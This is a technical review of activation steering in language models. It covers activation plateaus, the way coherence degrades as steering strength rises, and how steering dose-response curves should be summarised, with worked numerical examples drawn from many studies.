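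### What a first-order approximation predicts

For a small enough push, a smooth function is close to a straight line. If f(h) is the activation that a late layer computes from an earlier activation h, then

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αJv

Here the matrix J describes how sensitive the late layer is to each entry of h. The distance between the steered and unsteered activations is about α times the length of Jv, so doubling a small push should double the change. This is compatible with a plateau because the initial slope can be very small. That slope can't be used to predict where the response stops being linear.

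Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that the curve was sloped rather than flat at the start. They pushed activations near the start of GPT-2 small towards other real activations and measured the distance after the final layer. On average, the slope first differed from its initial value by more than 10% at a push of length 12, and was steepest at about 21. A typical activation at that point in the model has a length of about 56.

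Some researchers instead measure the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's next-token probabilities have changed. This can make a linear effect look like a plateau. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers and each unit of α adds 1 to the log-odds of one of them. At α = 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, the KL divergence is 0.03, 0.12, 0.43, 1.33 and 3.31. The KL curve starts almost flat and then rises in a nearly straight line, although the change in log-odds is exactly proportional to α. Giglemiani and colleagues saw a step-like KL curve even when they perturbed the last layer, just before the model computes its logits.

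### Plateaus and stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 small without changing their length. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. A steering vector added at right angles to the activation would have to be 0.84 times as long as the activation to turn it that far. When they started from random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change at once. They used KL divergence in both cases, so its shape can't explain the difference.

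In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) changed one prompt's activation into another's in small steps after the first layer of OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one test, both prompts described a house at the end of a street and differed only in the last word, "very" or "in". Qwen2-0.5B's final activation stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped about halfway through, then stayed close to the second's. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final activation changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions, while similar prompts can share one.

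The jump was sharper in larger models across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The curves were nearly straight in models with random weights and became sharper during training, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce the plateaus. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families. They didn't see them in Gemma, but later experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using rotations instead of a path between two prompts.

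### Activations built from SAE latents

If an activation were just a collection of independent SAE features, a synthetic activation built from such features should behave like a real one. Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic activations in two ways. The simpler method replaced each active latent with another that fires about as often, and kept the same strength. The structured method also roughly matched the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the others.

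When they pushed real activations towards artificial ones made with the structured recipe, the curve was steepest at an average length of 21.7, close to the 20.6 for real targets. The average was 24.8 for the simpler recipe and 26.2 for random points. But when the pushes started from artificial activations, the plateaus were weaker than those around real activations. Plateaus around the structured activations were about as strong as those around random points, and plateaus around the simpler ones were weaker still.

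SAE reconstructions of real activations had plateaus, so reconstruction error wasn't the main problem. The recipes for making artificial activations must have missed something about how latents combine. A researcher who adds known amounts of a feature to artificial activations may therefore see less of a plateau than the model shows on real text.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) studied newer Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In these models, random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations also lay in regions of low sensitivity. But two real activations had a stretch of high sensitivity between them, while two random points generally lay in the same region. The height of this barrier distinguished real pairs from random ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.996, depending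 on the model.

### The direction of the push

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that pushes towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than pushes towards a random point. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this comparison was flawed because a push from one activation towards another partly subtracts the original activation, and this subtraction itself has a large effect. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, real and random directions had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim later wrote in a note on the original post that he was less confident in the result.

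*Finding features in transformers* (2026) tested difference-in-means vectors for concepts such as English versus Mandarin in three models. These vectors left the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions did, while most SAE directions behaved like random ones. One of the researchers added in a comment that Qwen3-1.7B's text began to change at about the angle where the plateau ended and its later activations began to change. The share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80% near 20°, which corresponds to a relative strength of 0.36 for a perpendicular vector.

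Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, developed this into a more precise test. They rotated activations by an angle θ:

h(θ) = cos θ × h + sin θ × ‖h‖ × u

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to h. In the main experiment, they rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which the median movement over 30 short prompts exceeds a threshold.

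They first tried the same threshold for every direction, but sensitivity varied up to 70-fold on one measure. Some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost immediately. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the maximum response of the less responsive direction.

The test compares each direction with mixtures of the two. If the model responds only to the overall size of a push, once each direction's own sensitivity is taken into account, an even mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as either direction alone. If each direction has its own independent threshold, the mixture must be 41% larger, because only 71% of its length lies along each direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the possibilities with an exponent p:

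(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

Here x and y are the amounts along the two directions when a mixture breaks the plateau, and x₁ and y₁ are the amounts needed along each direction alone. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the required push is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push needed along either one alone. The table applies this formula to the median exponents in Gemma-2-9B.

| Directions | Median p | Extra push needed for an even mixture |
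|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Found by searching for a large effect | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The model treats the likely feature directions differently, but the difference is much smaller than the 41% that independent thresholds would give. For difference-in-means directions, the average exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and several layers, thresholds and output measures. Imperfect directions may partly explain the small effect. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But a high exponent alone doesn't identify a feature. In preliminary searches, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim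 found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Interference, correction or insensitivity

One proposed explanation is that models may ignore signals below a threshold to limit interference between features, which overlap when a model stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition). For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and activations have 4,096 dimensions, a push along a feature's own direction needs a length of 0.5 to reach the threshold, while a random push needs a length of about 32 because it adds only about 1/64 of its length to a typical feature. This would explain why random directions have longer plateaus and why mixtures can be less effective.

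In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, Lawrence Chan objected that the original results don't require superposition. He argued that a model that works well must give similar outputs for similar inputs, and that most random directions hardly affect the few directions that later layers read. Heimersheim replied that this doesn't explain how the model stays insensitive. With low sensitivity alone, the output would change slowly and in proportion to the size of the push, so the sudden jump needs another cause.

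Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, looked for the cause of these plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper with each layer between the push and the measurement. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path between two prompts removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant changed little. A version of the model without normalisation had nearly the same plateaus. So although normalisation can make the effect of strong steering level off, the plateau at low strengths doesn't depend on it.

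Later layers can also weaken a push. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that the part of an activation along an injected vector shrank exponentially over later layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2. They suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs very large strengths.

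Cancellation of this kind lowers the gain but doesn't necessarily create a plateau. If each of ten layers removes 20% of a push, only about 11% remains, but doubling the push still doubles the remainder. A plateau followed by a jump requires layers to remove a larger share of small pushes than of large ones. Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution, which points to a lower gain. They found no such cancellation in GPT-2, where researchers first described activation plateaus, so cancellation can't be the general cause of plateaus.

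The mixture test is the best evidence that the response depends on specific directions, since general insensitivity would give p = 2. It doesn't show that the model is correcting errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could come from a broader learned robustness, or from layers that return activations to a curved surface where real activations lie.

### Null results and early slopes

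A steering vector that does nothing at a low strength may still work at a higher one. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tests SAE features at strengths from 0 to 20 to find the lowest strength that shifts a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. If no strength in that range does so, the study records the feature's threshold as above 20 rather than calling the feature inert.

A slope fitted near zero can be just as misleading. Suppose an effect grows by 0.5 points per unit of α up to α = 4 and by 10 points per unit after that. Measurements at α = 1 and α = 2 fit a straight line through zero, which gives a predicted effect of 5 points at α = 10, but the true effect is 62 points.

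The strength needed can also differ between prompts. Finlayson and colleagues chose a separate strength for each activation, just enough to move it into the region for the target language. When they steered from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones than a fixed strength.

Most of these experiments perturbed early layers, and several changed only the last token. Plateaus should generally be weaker when researchers steer a middle layer, because fewer layers follow the push. Janiak and colleagues saw this in Qwen2-1.5B, where the jump was smoother when they perturbed activations after layer 7 than after layer 1.

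### Plateaus that come from the analysis

Measuring only when a response crosses a threshold can make a straight line look like a plateau. If one response grows by 1 per unit of push and another by 4, the first crosses a threshold of 20 at a push length of 20 and the second at 5, though neither starts flat. Giglemiani and colleagues measured plateaus by recording when the distance passed 20, so a late crossing could reflect a shallow slope instead of a plateau. Measuring the angle at which a plateau breaks has the same weakness unless the researcher also examines the whole curve.

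The way the model picks tokens can also create a threshold. If it always picks the most likely token, and the target token's logit starts 3 below the highest logit, a push that closes the gap by 1 per unit of steering strength α won't change the text until α reaches 3, even though the logits change linearly from the start.

Averaging over prompts can hide plateaus. Suppose ten prompts each switch from no effect (0) to full effect (1), the first at α = 1, the second at α = 2 and so on up to 10. Their mean rises in a straight line, although every prompt has a plateau and a jump. Their median stays at 0 through α = 4, although four prompts have already switched by then, and reaches 1 at α = 6. Lee and Heimersheim warn that their own averages may hide the shapes of individual curves. Janiak and colleagues also measured the steepest slope of each curve separately, a measure that doesn't depend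 on where the jump occurs.

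## How far can steering be increased before the text breaks down?

Stronger steering usually makes a model's text less coherent, and past some point it also weakens the intended behaviour. The largest safe value of α depends on the vector, the layer, how many tokens are steered and how long the text is.

### The cost of weak steering

For a language model, cross-entropy is the average of minus the log-probability of the actual next token, so it rises as predictions get worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, steering with a small α raises it by about

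½ × V × α²

As before, M is the amount each unit of α adds to a token's logit. V is the variance of M over the tokens the model might write next, averaged over contexts.

The increase in cross-entropy has no term proportional to α because the theorem assumes a perfectly trained model. Such a model's cross-entropy is already at its minimum, where a smooth curve is flat. Only the variance of M matters, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

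The target concept's probability, by contrast, at first rises in proportion to α. Halving a small α therefore halves that increase but cuts the damage by three quarters. The table returns to the earlier example of a model choosing between "fine", "glad" and "ecstatic", and now includes the damage.

| α | Probability of a joyful word | Increase in cross-entropy | Estimate from ½Vα² |
|---|---|---|---|
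| 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 2.14 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 5.26 | 2.02 |

Raising α from 4 to 6 adds only 0.06 to the probability of a joyful word, but it adds 3.1 to the cross-entropy, which multiplies perplexity by about 23. At α = 6 the quadratic estimate is far too low, because it describes the curve only near zero.

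Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how steering changes cross-entropy on a million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text. In every model they tested, cross-entropy was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at high strengths. Predictions on the plateau are poor, because very strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt. A model that gives the same probabilities in every context can do no better than predict each token by its overall frequency.

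Cross-entropy can also overstate the damage, because it rises even when steering only makes the intended changes. A model steered to write joyful words where ordinary text has neutral ones will predict ordinary text worse, even if its own writing is fluent. Researchers therefore also need to judge the text that the steered model writes.

### Sweeps across many behaviours

Earlier work had looked for a usable range of steering strengths. In October 2024, Anthropic reported a "sweet spot" for steering with SAE features, between factors of −5 and 5, that didn't significantly reduce the model's capabilities. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared a commercial feature-steering tool with ordinary prompting and found that steering did not reliably keep text coherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that two projects from 2025 also varied the strength. The benchmark AxBench tracked an overall steering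 score, and a study of persona vectors tracked the expression of character traits.

AxBench ranked SAEs among the least effective steering methods. dlouapre investigated why and found that only a narrow range of steering strengths was useful, with the best at about half the length of a typical activation in the steered layer. Adding a perpendicular vector of that length rotates a typical activation by about 27°.

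Bas and Novak (2025) ran a broader sweep in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They built difference-in-means vectors for 50 behaviours, from writing in capital letters to deception and imitating Marie Curie. They added the vectors at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the trait, how coherent it was and how relevant it was to the question.

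On average, trait scores rose at low coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, still gained from stronger steering. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted answers.

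Different judges may explain why the trait score follows an inverted U rather than the S-curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicted for a concept's total probability. Their judge only had to decide whether the concept was present, so broken text might still pass, whereas a high trait score may require an answer coherent enough to show the trait. Suppose the trait score is the probability of a joyful word multiplied by coherence, and coherence is 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 at α = 0, 2, 4 and 6. The score is then 0.12, 0.48, 0.56 and 0.20, which peaks at α = 4 even though joyful words keep becoming more likely.

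Missing scores can hide some of the damage from strong steering. Bas and Novak left out answers when the judge refused to score them or gave too little probability to numerical scores. If broken text is left out more often, the average scores at high steering coefficients will be too high.

The results also differed by type of behaviour. Steering did about as well as prompting for personality traits (an average score of 91 against 88) but much worse for public figures (51 against 89). Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply facts about a person's life, in which case a higher coefficient won't improve the results for public figures.

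They also tested whether the separation between the positive and negative examples predicts steering success. Across the 50 behaviours, this separation's correlation with the average trait score was −0.045. The paper describes the separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores, so the result doesn't rule out every measure of separation as a predictor.

For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples worked at higher coefficients. Part of the reason may be their length. If two groups of n examples have true means a distance D apart, and activations typically lie a distance s from their group's mean, the squared length of the estimated vector averages

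D² + 2s²/n

With D = 5 and s = 20, the vector has a typical length of 10.2 for 10 examples per group and 5.7 for 100. A coefficient of 5 then adds a vector of length 51 with 10 examples and 29 with 100. The extra length is noise, which can damage the text without promoting the trait. Bas and Novak found that the raw differences shrank as they added examples, so some of the apparent tolerance for higher coefficients could come from the added vectors being shorter.

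### A sweep that didn't reach its peak

Performance doesn't always decline within the tested range. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) steered a small reasoning model away from reflection, in which it rechecks its work or changes approach. The original method finds reflective paragraphs by searching for words such as "wait" and "verify". The improved version keeps only the 36 of 541 positions where the model reliably reflected again when the researchers restarted it from there. It also removes directions that carry information about the question.

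The table shows accuracy on 500 mathematics problems. Negative values of α reduce reflection.

| α | Original vector | Improved vector |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.426 | 0.504 |
| −50 | 0.348 | 0.366 |
| −20 | 0.258 | 0.260 |
| 0 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 20 | 0.126 | |
| 50 | 0.070 | |
| 70 | 0.038 | |

Accuracy was highest at −100, the most extreme negative setting in the sweep, so the best strength could be beyond −100. With the improved vector, the gain grew nearly in proportion to the strength, from 0.078 at −20 to 0.322 at −100.

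However, the sweep limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which probably changed the curve. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens increased the unsteered model's accuracy from 0.182 to 0.608, so the shorter limit must have cut off many solutions. Steering made answers about a third shorter, which helps a model finish within the limit. With the longer limit, the improved vector at −100 raised accuracy to 0.784, a gain of 0.176, about half the gain in the sweep.

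A strength of −100 may also be less extreme than it sounds, because Zhuang and colleagues scaled their vectors to length one and added them only at certain paragraph boundaries. Many other studies steer every token, so their strengths aren't comparable with this one even if the vectors have the same length.

### Entering and leaving a register

The limit can also depend on the starting text. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. An artist on the team rated each of the book's 529 paragraphs for storminess from 0 to 12. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations for calm and stormy paragraphs.

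The team tried eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of the model's 28 layers, or 224 settings. They steered calm and stormy passages in both directions. A probe scored the storminess of each continuation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its coherence from 1 to 5.

Steering was most effective in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence fell as strength increased. Conrad's own passages averaged 4.91 for coherence, while the eight settings the team chose for the installation averaged 3.5. At some extreme settings, the judge declined to rate any of the continuations.

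Steering from calm to storm was easier than steering from storm to calm. The probe may explain part of this difference, since Wei and colleagues warn that it could rate broken text as an extreme storm. Broken text would then count as a success when steering toward storm but as a failure when steering toward calm. A sweep that starts only from neutral text would miss such a difference.

Wei and colleagues chose their settings by discarding those with an average coherence of 2.5 or less, then looking among the rest for ones that produced a range of storm levels. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly recommend first finding the highest strength without clear degeneration, then choosing the strength below it that best expresses the concept within a fixed limit on damage. They also suggest adjusting the strength to the prompt, because in their theory the best strength for a given token varies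 between contexts.

### Why strong steering breaks text

Steering can break the text partly because the push can be far larger than the activation's normal variation along the steering direction. Suppose activations have length 100 and vary evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Their typical component along any one direction is 100 ÷ √4,096, or about 1.6. A push of length 50 is 32 times as large as that, although it is only half the activation's length (a relative strength of 0.5). Real activations vary more along some directions than others, so the ratio depends on the steering vector.

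Normalisation then shrinks everything else in the copy of the activation that the next layer reads, including the information about grammar and subject needed to continue the text.

Strong steering also concentrates probability on a few tokens. Because researchers usually add the same vector at every step, the vector favours the same tokens each time. If a token has probability p at every step, runs of it average 1/(1 − p) tokens, which is 2 for p = 0.5, 10 for p = 0.9 and 20 for p = 0.95. One of Wei and colleagues' examples of incoherent text ends in a long run of the word "sailors".

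Broken text makes further breakdown more likely, because the model reads its own output. In the installation, the model continued from its last ten passages. A judge model rated 82% of continuations as clean when all ten passages were clean, but 28% when all ten were degenerate. The judge flagged half of the passages the model wrote without steering, compared with 65% under ordinary steering, so a long run can break down even without steering.

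Wei and colleagues tried to stop this feedback by generating a new passage whenever a probe detected degeneration. This improved the share of clean continuations after contaminated contexts by 15%. They also tried steering constantly away from degeneration, which made no clear difference. In long runs with a context of 100 passages, rejecting flagged passages reduced degeneration by a factor of two to three. But in runs with one passage per paragraph of the book, rejection also made the text follow the intended storm less closely, and the rank correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.79.

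A steering strength that works well for one-word answers may ruin an essay, because even a small chance of breaking down at each token adds up over a long text. If that chance is 0.1% and the text never recovers, a 300-token answer stays intact 74% of the time. If it is 1%, the figure falls to 5%.

### Size and direction

A large steering vector might change a model's answer mainly because of its length, which researchers can check by adding other vectors of the same length. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran this test with function vectors, which they built by averaging the outputs of attention heads that help with a task. They tested a Qwen model on putting verbs into the past tense and a Llama model on translating English words into Spanish.

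The prompts included examples with shuffled answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Shih and colleagues measured how much each intervention raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to an alternative. On their scale, 0 is no improvement and 1 is the improvement from copying in the activations for an unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

The task's own vector scored 0.54 in Qwen and 0.82 in Llama, but these vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the activations for shuffled and unshuffled prompts at that layer.

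In Llama, the result depended on the vector's direction, since four other vectors of the same length, including a random one, scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, three other meaningful vectors scored 0.61 to 0.67, slightly more than the task's own vector, and a random vector scored 0.18. A vector that works at high strength may therefore have little specific connection to the task.

When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to the size of the natural difference, the scores fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. These low scores don't imply a threshold, because a proportional response would also produce low scores, of 0.544 ÷ 77 = 0.007 in Qwen and 0.824 ÷ 26 = 0.032 in Llama. The Qwen score matches this prediction, but two strengths are too few to show that the response is linear.

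When the researchers subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it, its task-specific effect disappeared, so the steering didn't seem to switch the model into a new state that could sustain itself.

A well-aimed edit can work with a smaller change. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a hidden state and write it down at each step. They changed the written state's internal value along 16 directions that carried it. In one version of the task, the model computed its next step from the new value 80% of the time. A function vector produced the target step 64% of the time, and the change it made was about 2.2 times as large. Between 87% and 94% of that larger change's squared length lay outside the 16 directions, where it could affect other things. These experiments measured answers, not fluency, so they don't show which edits break longer text.

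### Rotation and length

Adding a vector usually lengthens an activation as well as turning it. To avoid the added length, Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, propose rotating the activation while keeping its length constant. They choose a plane that contains the concept's direction and rotate only the part of the activation in that plane. Activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so the same angle is easier to use at different layers than the same coefficient.

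When steering rotates an activation, a larger angle doesn't always add more of the concept, because a 360° turn leaves the activation unchanged. If the plane of rotation is fixed, the length of the activation's component in that plane also limits the effect. For example, if an activation of length 100 has a component of length 20 in the plane, no rotation can raise its cosine with the concept above 0.2.

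Aparin and Gaintseva instead use a separate plane for each activation, containing both the activation and the concept's direction, so they can give every token the same target cosine t. They compared this with adding just enough of the vector to each token's activation to reach the same cosine. Both methods produce the same direction, but addition makes the activation longer. An activation that starts at right angles to the concept becomes 1/√(1 − t²) times as long, which is 5% longer for t = 0.3, 15% for t = 0.5 and 40% for t = 0.7.

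Preserving the length of activations didn't keep the model stable under strong steering. At high target cosines, rotation at constant length led to much higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than addition did, and it reduced scores more on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In a comparison of two other length-preserving methods, turning every activation by the same angle led to much higher perplexity at high strengths than adding a fixed vector and then restoring the original length.

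To isolate the effect of length, Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied the rotated activations by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. For a target cosine of 0.7, a factor of 1.2 always gave the lowest perplexity. Perplexity with a factor of 1 was about 1.8 times as high, a difference of about 0.6 in cross-entropy. Scores for the steered concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Since 1.2 was the largest factor they tried, the best factor could be larger.

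One suggestion is that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the concept. But the next layer reads a normalised copy, which is the same for two activations that differ only in length. Length matters only when the model adds the outputs of later layers to the residual stream. If a later layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 30, it turns an activation of length 100 by 17° and one of length 120 by 14°. Extra length may therefore help by reducing how far the activation is turned by later layers that respond badly to the steering.

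### Curved paths

If real activations lie on a curved surface, a straight push can move them off it. Moving 5 units along a tangent ends 1.2 units outside a circle of radius 10, but 4.1 units outside a circle of radius 1. The distance from the surface increases with both the curvature and the steering strength.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) try to make steering follow the curve of the activation space. They map activations into a space built from polynomial combinations of their entries, move in a straight line there, and convert the result back into an ordinary activation. They also add back the part of the original activation that the mapping couldn't represent. The same step in the new space can therefore change different activations by different amounts and in different directions.

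On synthetic data with low curvature, straight and curved steering performed about equally well. With high curvature, straight steering moved points much further from the surface than curved steering did, and the gap grew with steering strength.

The evidence from language models is less clear. Raval and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test four behaviours in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. Curved steering produced the larger shift in seven of the eight comparisons. In Llama, for example, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. But when they tested four traits in open-ended answers, straight steering did better on three of them in Llama. In Phi, curved steering did better on two, worse on one and equally well on one.

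The two methods measure steering strength in different spaces, so the same α doesn't mean an equally large push. In Phi, straight steering never shifted a multiple-choice answer by more than 2.9 points, which could mean its pushes were too weak. A comparison at equal length, like the one by Shih and colleagues, would help separate the effect of the path's shape from the effect of its size. The main results cover only how strongly a behaviour appears, so they don't show that curved paths keep text coherent at higher strengths.

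### Changing the number of steered layers

Some scale factors have almost no middle range between having little effect and breaking the text. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) multiplies the keys of an instruction's tokens by a factor α instead of adding a vector. Keys are vectors that help determine how much attention each token receives. Multiplying a key by α multiplies its attention score by α before a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention.

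Suppose an instruction token has a score of 1 and 50 other tokens have scores of 0. The instruction token gets 5% of the attention at α = 1, 13% at α = 2, 52% at α = 4 and 98% at α = 8. Raising α further hardly increases its share. If the token's score is negative, a larger α reduces its share.

Kang and Kim found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy at following instructions was stable for steering factors from 10 to 100,000. Raising the factor above about 100 barely increased the share of output tokens that steering changed. They therefore kept the factor at 100 and varied the number of steered layers, starting with the layers whose steering most affected the rest of the model. Steering one or two layers throughout an answer helped slightly, but steering more layers sharply reduced accuracy.

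Their full method chooses the number of layers separately for each token. It first steers all of them and checks the resulting top token. If the unsteered model gives that token at least half the probability of its own top token, the method accepts it. Otherwise it halves the number of layers and tries again. If no setting passes, it uses the unsteered probabilities. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, this raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.8%.

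When the model always writes the top token, the rule ensures that each accepted token can lower the unsteered log-probability by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The rule also prevents steering from changing the choice when the unsteered model gives its top token a probability above two thirds, because no other token can then have half as much.

Kang and Kim also used mathematics problems that required a particular answer format. The unsteered model followed the format 79.2% of the time and got 82.7% of the answers right. An existing method that changes attention with a fixed strength raised format-following to 98.9% but lowered accuracy to 62.7%, even after tuning. Their own method reached 99.1% for format-following and 86.9% for accuracy. Adding the probability check to two existing methods also substantially reduced the damage from excessive steering. Both methods change attention, so these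 tests don't show how well the check would work for steering vectors added to the residual stream.

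## How should steering dose-response curves be summarised and compared?

A dose-response curve plots a measured effect against steering strength. To compare vectors, models or settings, researchers usually reduce each curve to one or two numbers, but a summary that suits one shape can be misleading for another. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three shapes among five traits in one model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength until the output abruptly collapsed. Steering towards eagerness to use tools worsened performance at intermediate strengths, then produced a different but stable behaviour at high strengths. For persistence and risk calibration, stronger steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour of asking the user, without producing a new behaviour.

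### What each summary assumes

The simplest summary is the effect at one dose. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* subtracts a trait's unsteered score from its score at α = 2.5, averages the difference over several layers, and calls the trait steerable only if the result is at least 10 points. The effect at one dose describes the whole curve only if the effect is proportional to the dose. A trait whose score rises from 20 unsteered to 70 at α = 1.5, then falls to 25 at α = 2.5, would gain 5 points and fail the test.

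Reporting the best dose avoids that problem. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect among the strengths at which ratings for fluency and prompt-following both exceed 85%. This method requires no assumption about the curve's shape, but picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. If nine strengths all have no effect and their scores have independent errors of 2 points, the best one will on average appear to add 3 points.

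In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) fit a straight line instead. They gave models multiple-choice questions and took the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They averaged this difference over a dataset at each of seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and defined steerability as the slope of the least-squares line. A steerability of 2 means that each unit of the multiplier adds about 2 to the average logit difference. They chose logits because the softmax would bend the curve. To measure how well a vector transfers to a new kind of prompt, they divided its steerability on those prompts by the steerability of a vector built from them.

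Summarising a dose-response curve by the slope of a fitted line allows for an offset but treats the curve as straight over the tested doses. If the effects at five evenly spaced doses are 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, the slope is zero, just as it would be for a vector with no effect.

A rank correlation between dose and effect assumes only that the effect keeps moving in one direction as the dose increases. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it equals 1 whether the effect rises from 0 to 0.01 or from 0 to 1. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) therefore reports it alongside a progress curve, which shows the share of the intended change achieved at each dose. The paper measures changes to unrelated outputs separately.

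The most detailed summary is a fitted S-curve, often written as

effect = E₀ + (E_max − E₀) × dⁿ/(dⁿ + EC50ⁿ)

Here d is the dose, E₀ and E_max are the lower and upper levels, and n sets the steepness. The EC50 is the dose at which the effect is halfway between E₀ and E_max. Pharmacologists call a drug more potent if its EC50 is lower and more effective if its maximum is higher. The formula assumes that the response never reverses direction and that it levels off at both ends. The theory of the softmax makes this plausible for a concept's total probability but doesn't guarantee it for a judge's scores.

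The data must also reach the upper level. For example, two curves with n = 3 and E₀ = 0 could have maxima of 1 and 2 and EC50s of 5 and 6.3, respectively. At a dose of 2, their effects would be 0.060 and 0.062. A researcher who tested no higher doses could not tell the curves apart, although one maximum is twice the other.

### One shifted curve, several answers

Suppose a vector's effect at dose d is d³/(d³ + EC50³), and two settings differ only in their EC50, which is 5 in one and 6 in the other. The table compares the summaries, with slopes calculated from doses three units apart.

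| Summary | EC50 of 5 | EC50 of 6 | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect at dose 3 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Effect at dose 9 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Effect at dose 15 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Slope, doses 0 to 6 | 0.106 | 0.083 | 0.79 |
| Slope, doses 0 to 15 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 1.00 |
| Slope, doses 9 to 15 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 1.52 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EC50 | 5 | 6 | 1.20 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

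The vector seems to lose more than a third of its effect in the second setting at some doses and almost none at others. Its slope can be lower than in the first setting, equal or higher, depending on the range of doses. Only the EC50 and the maximum together identify what changed.

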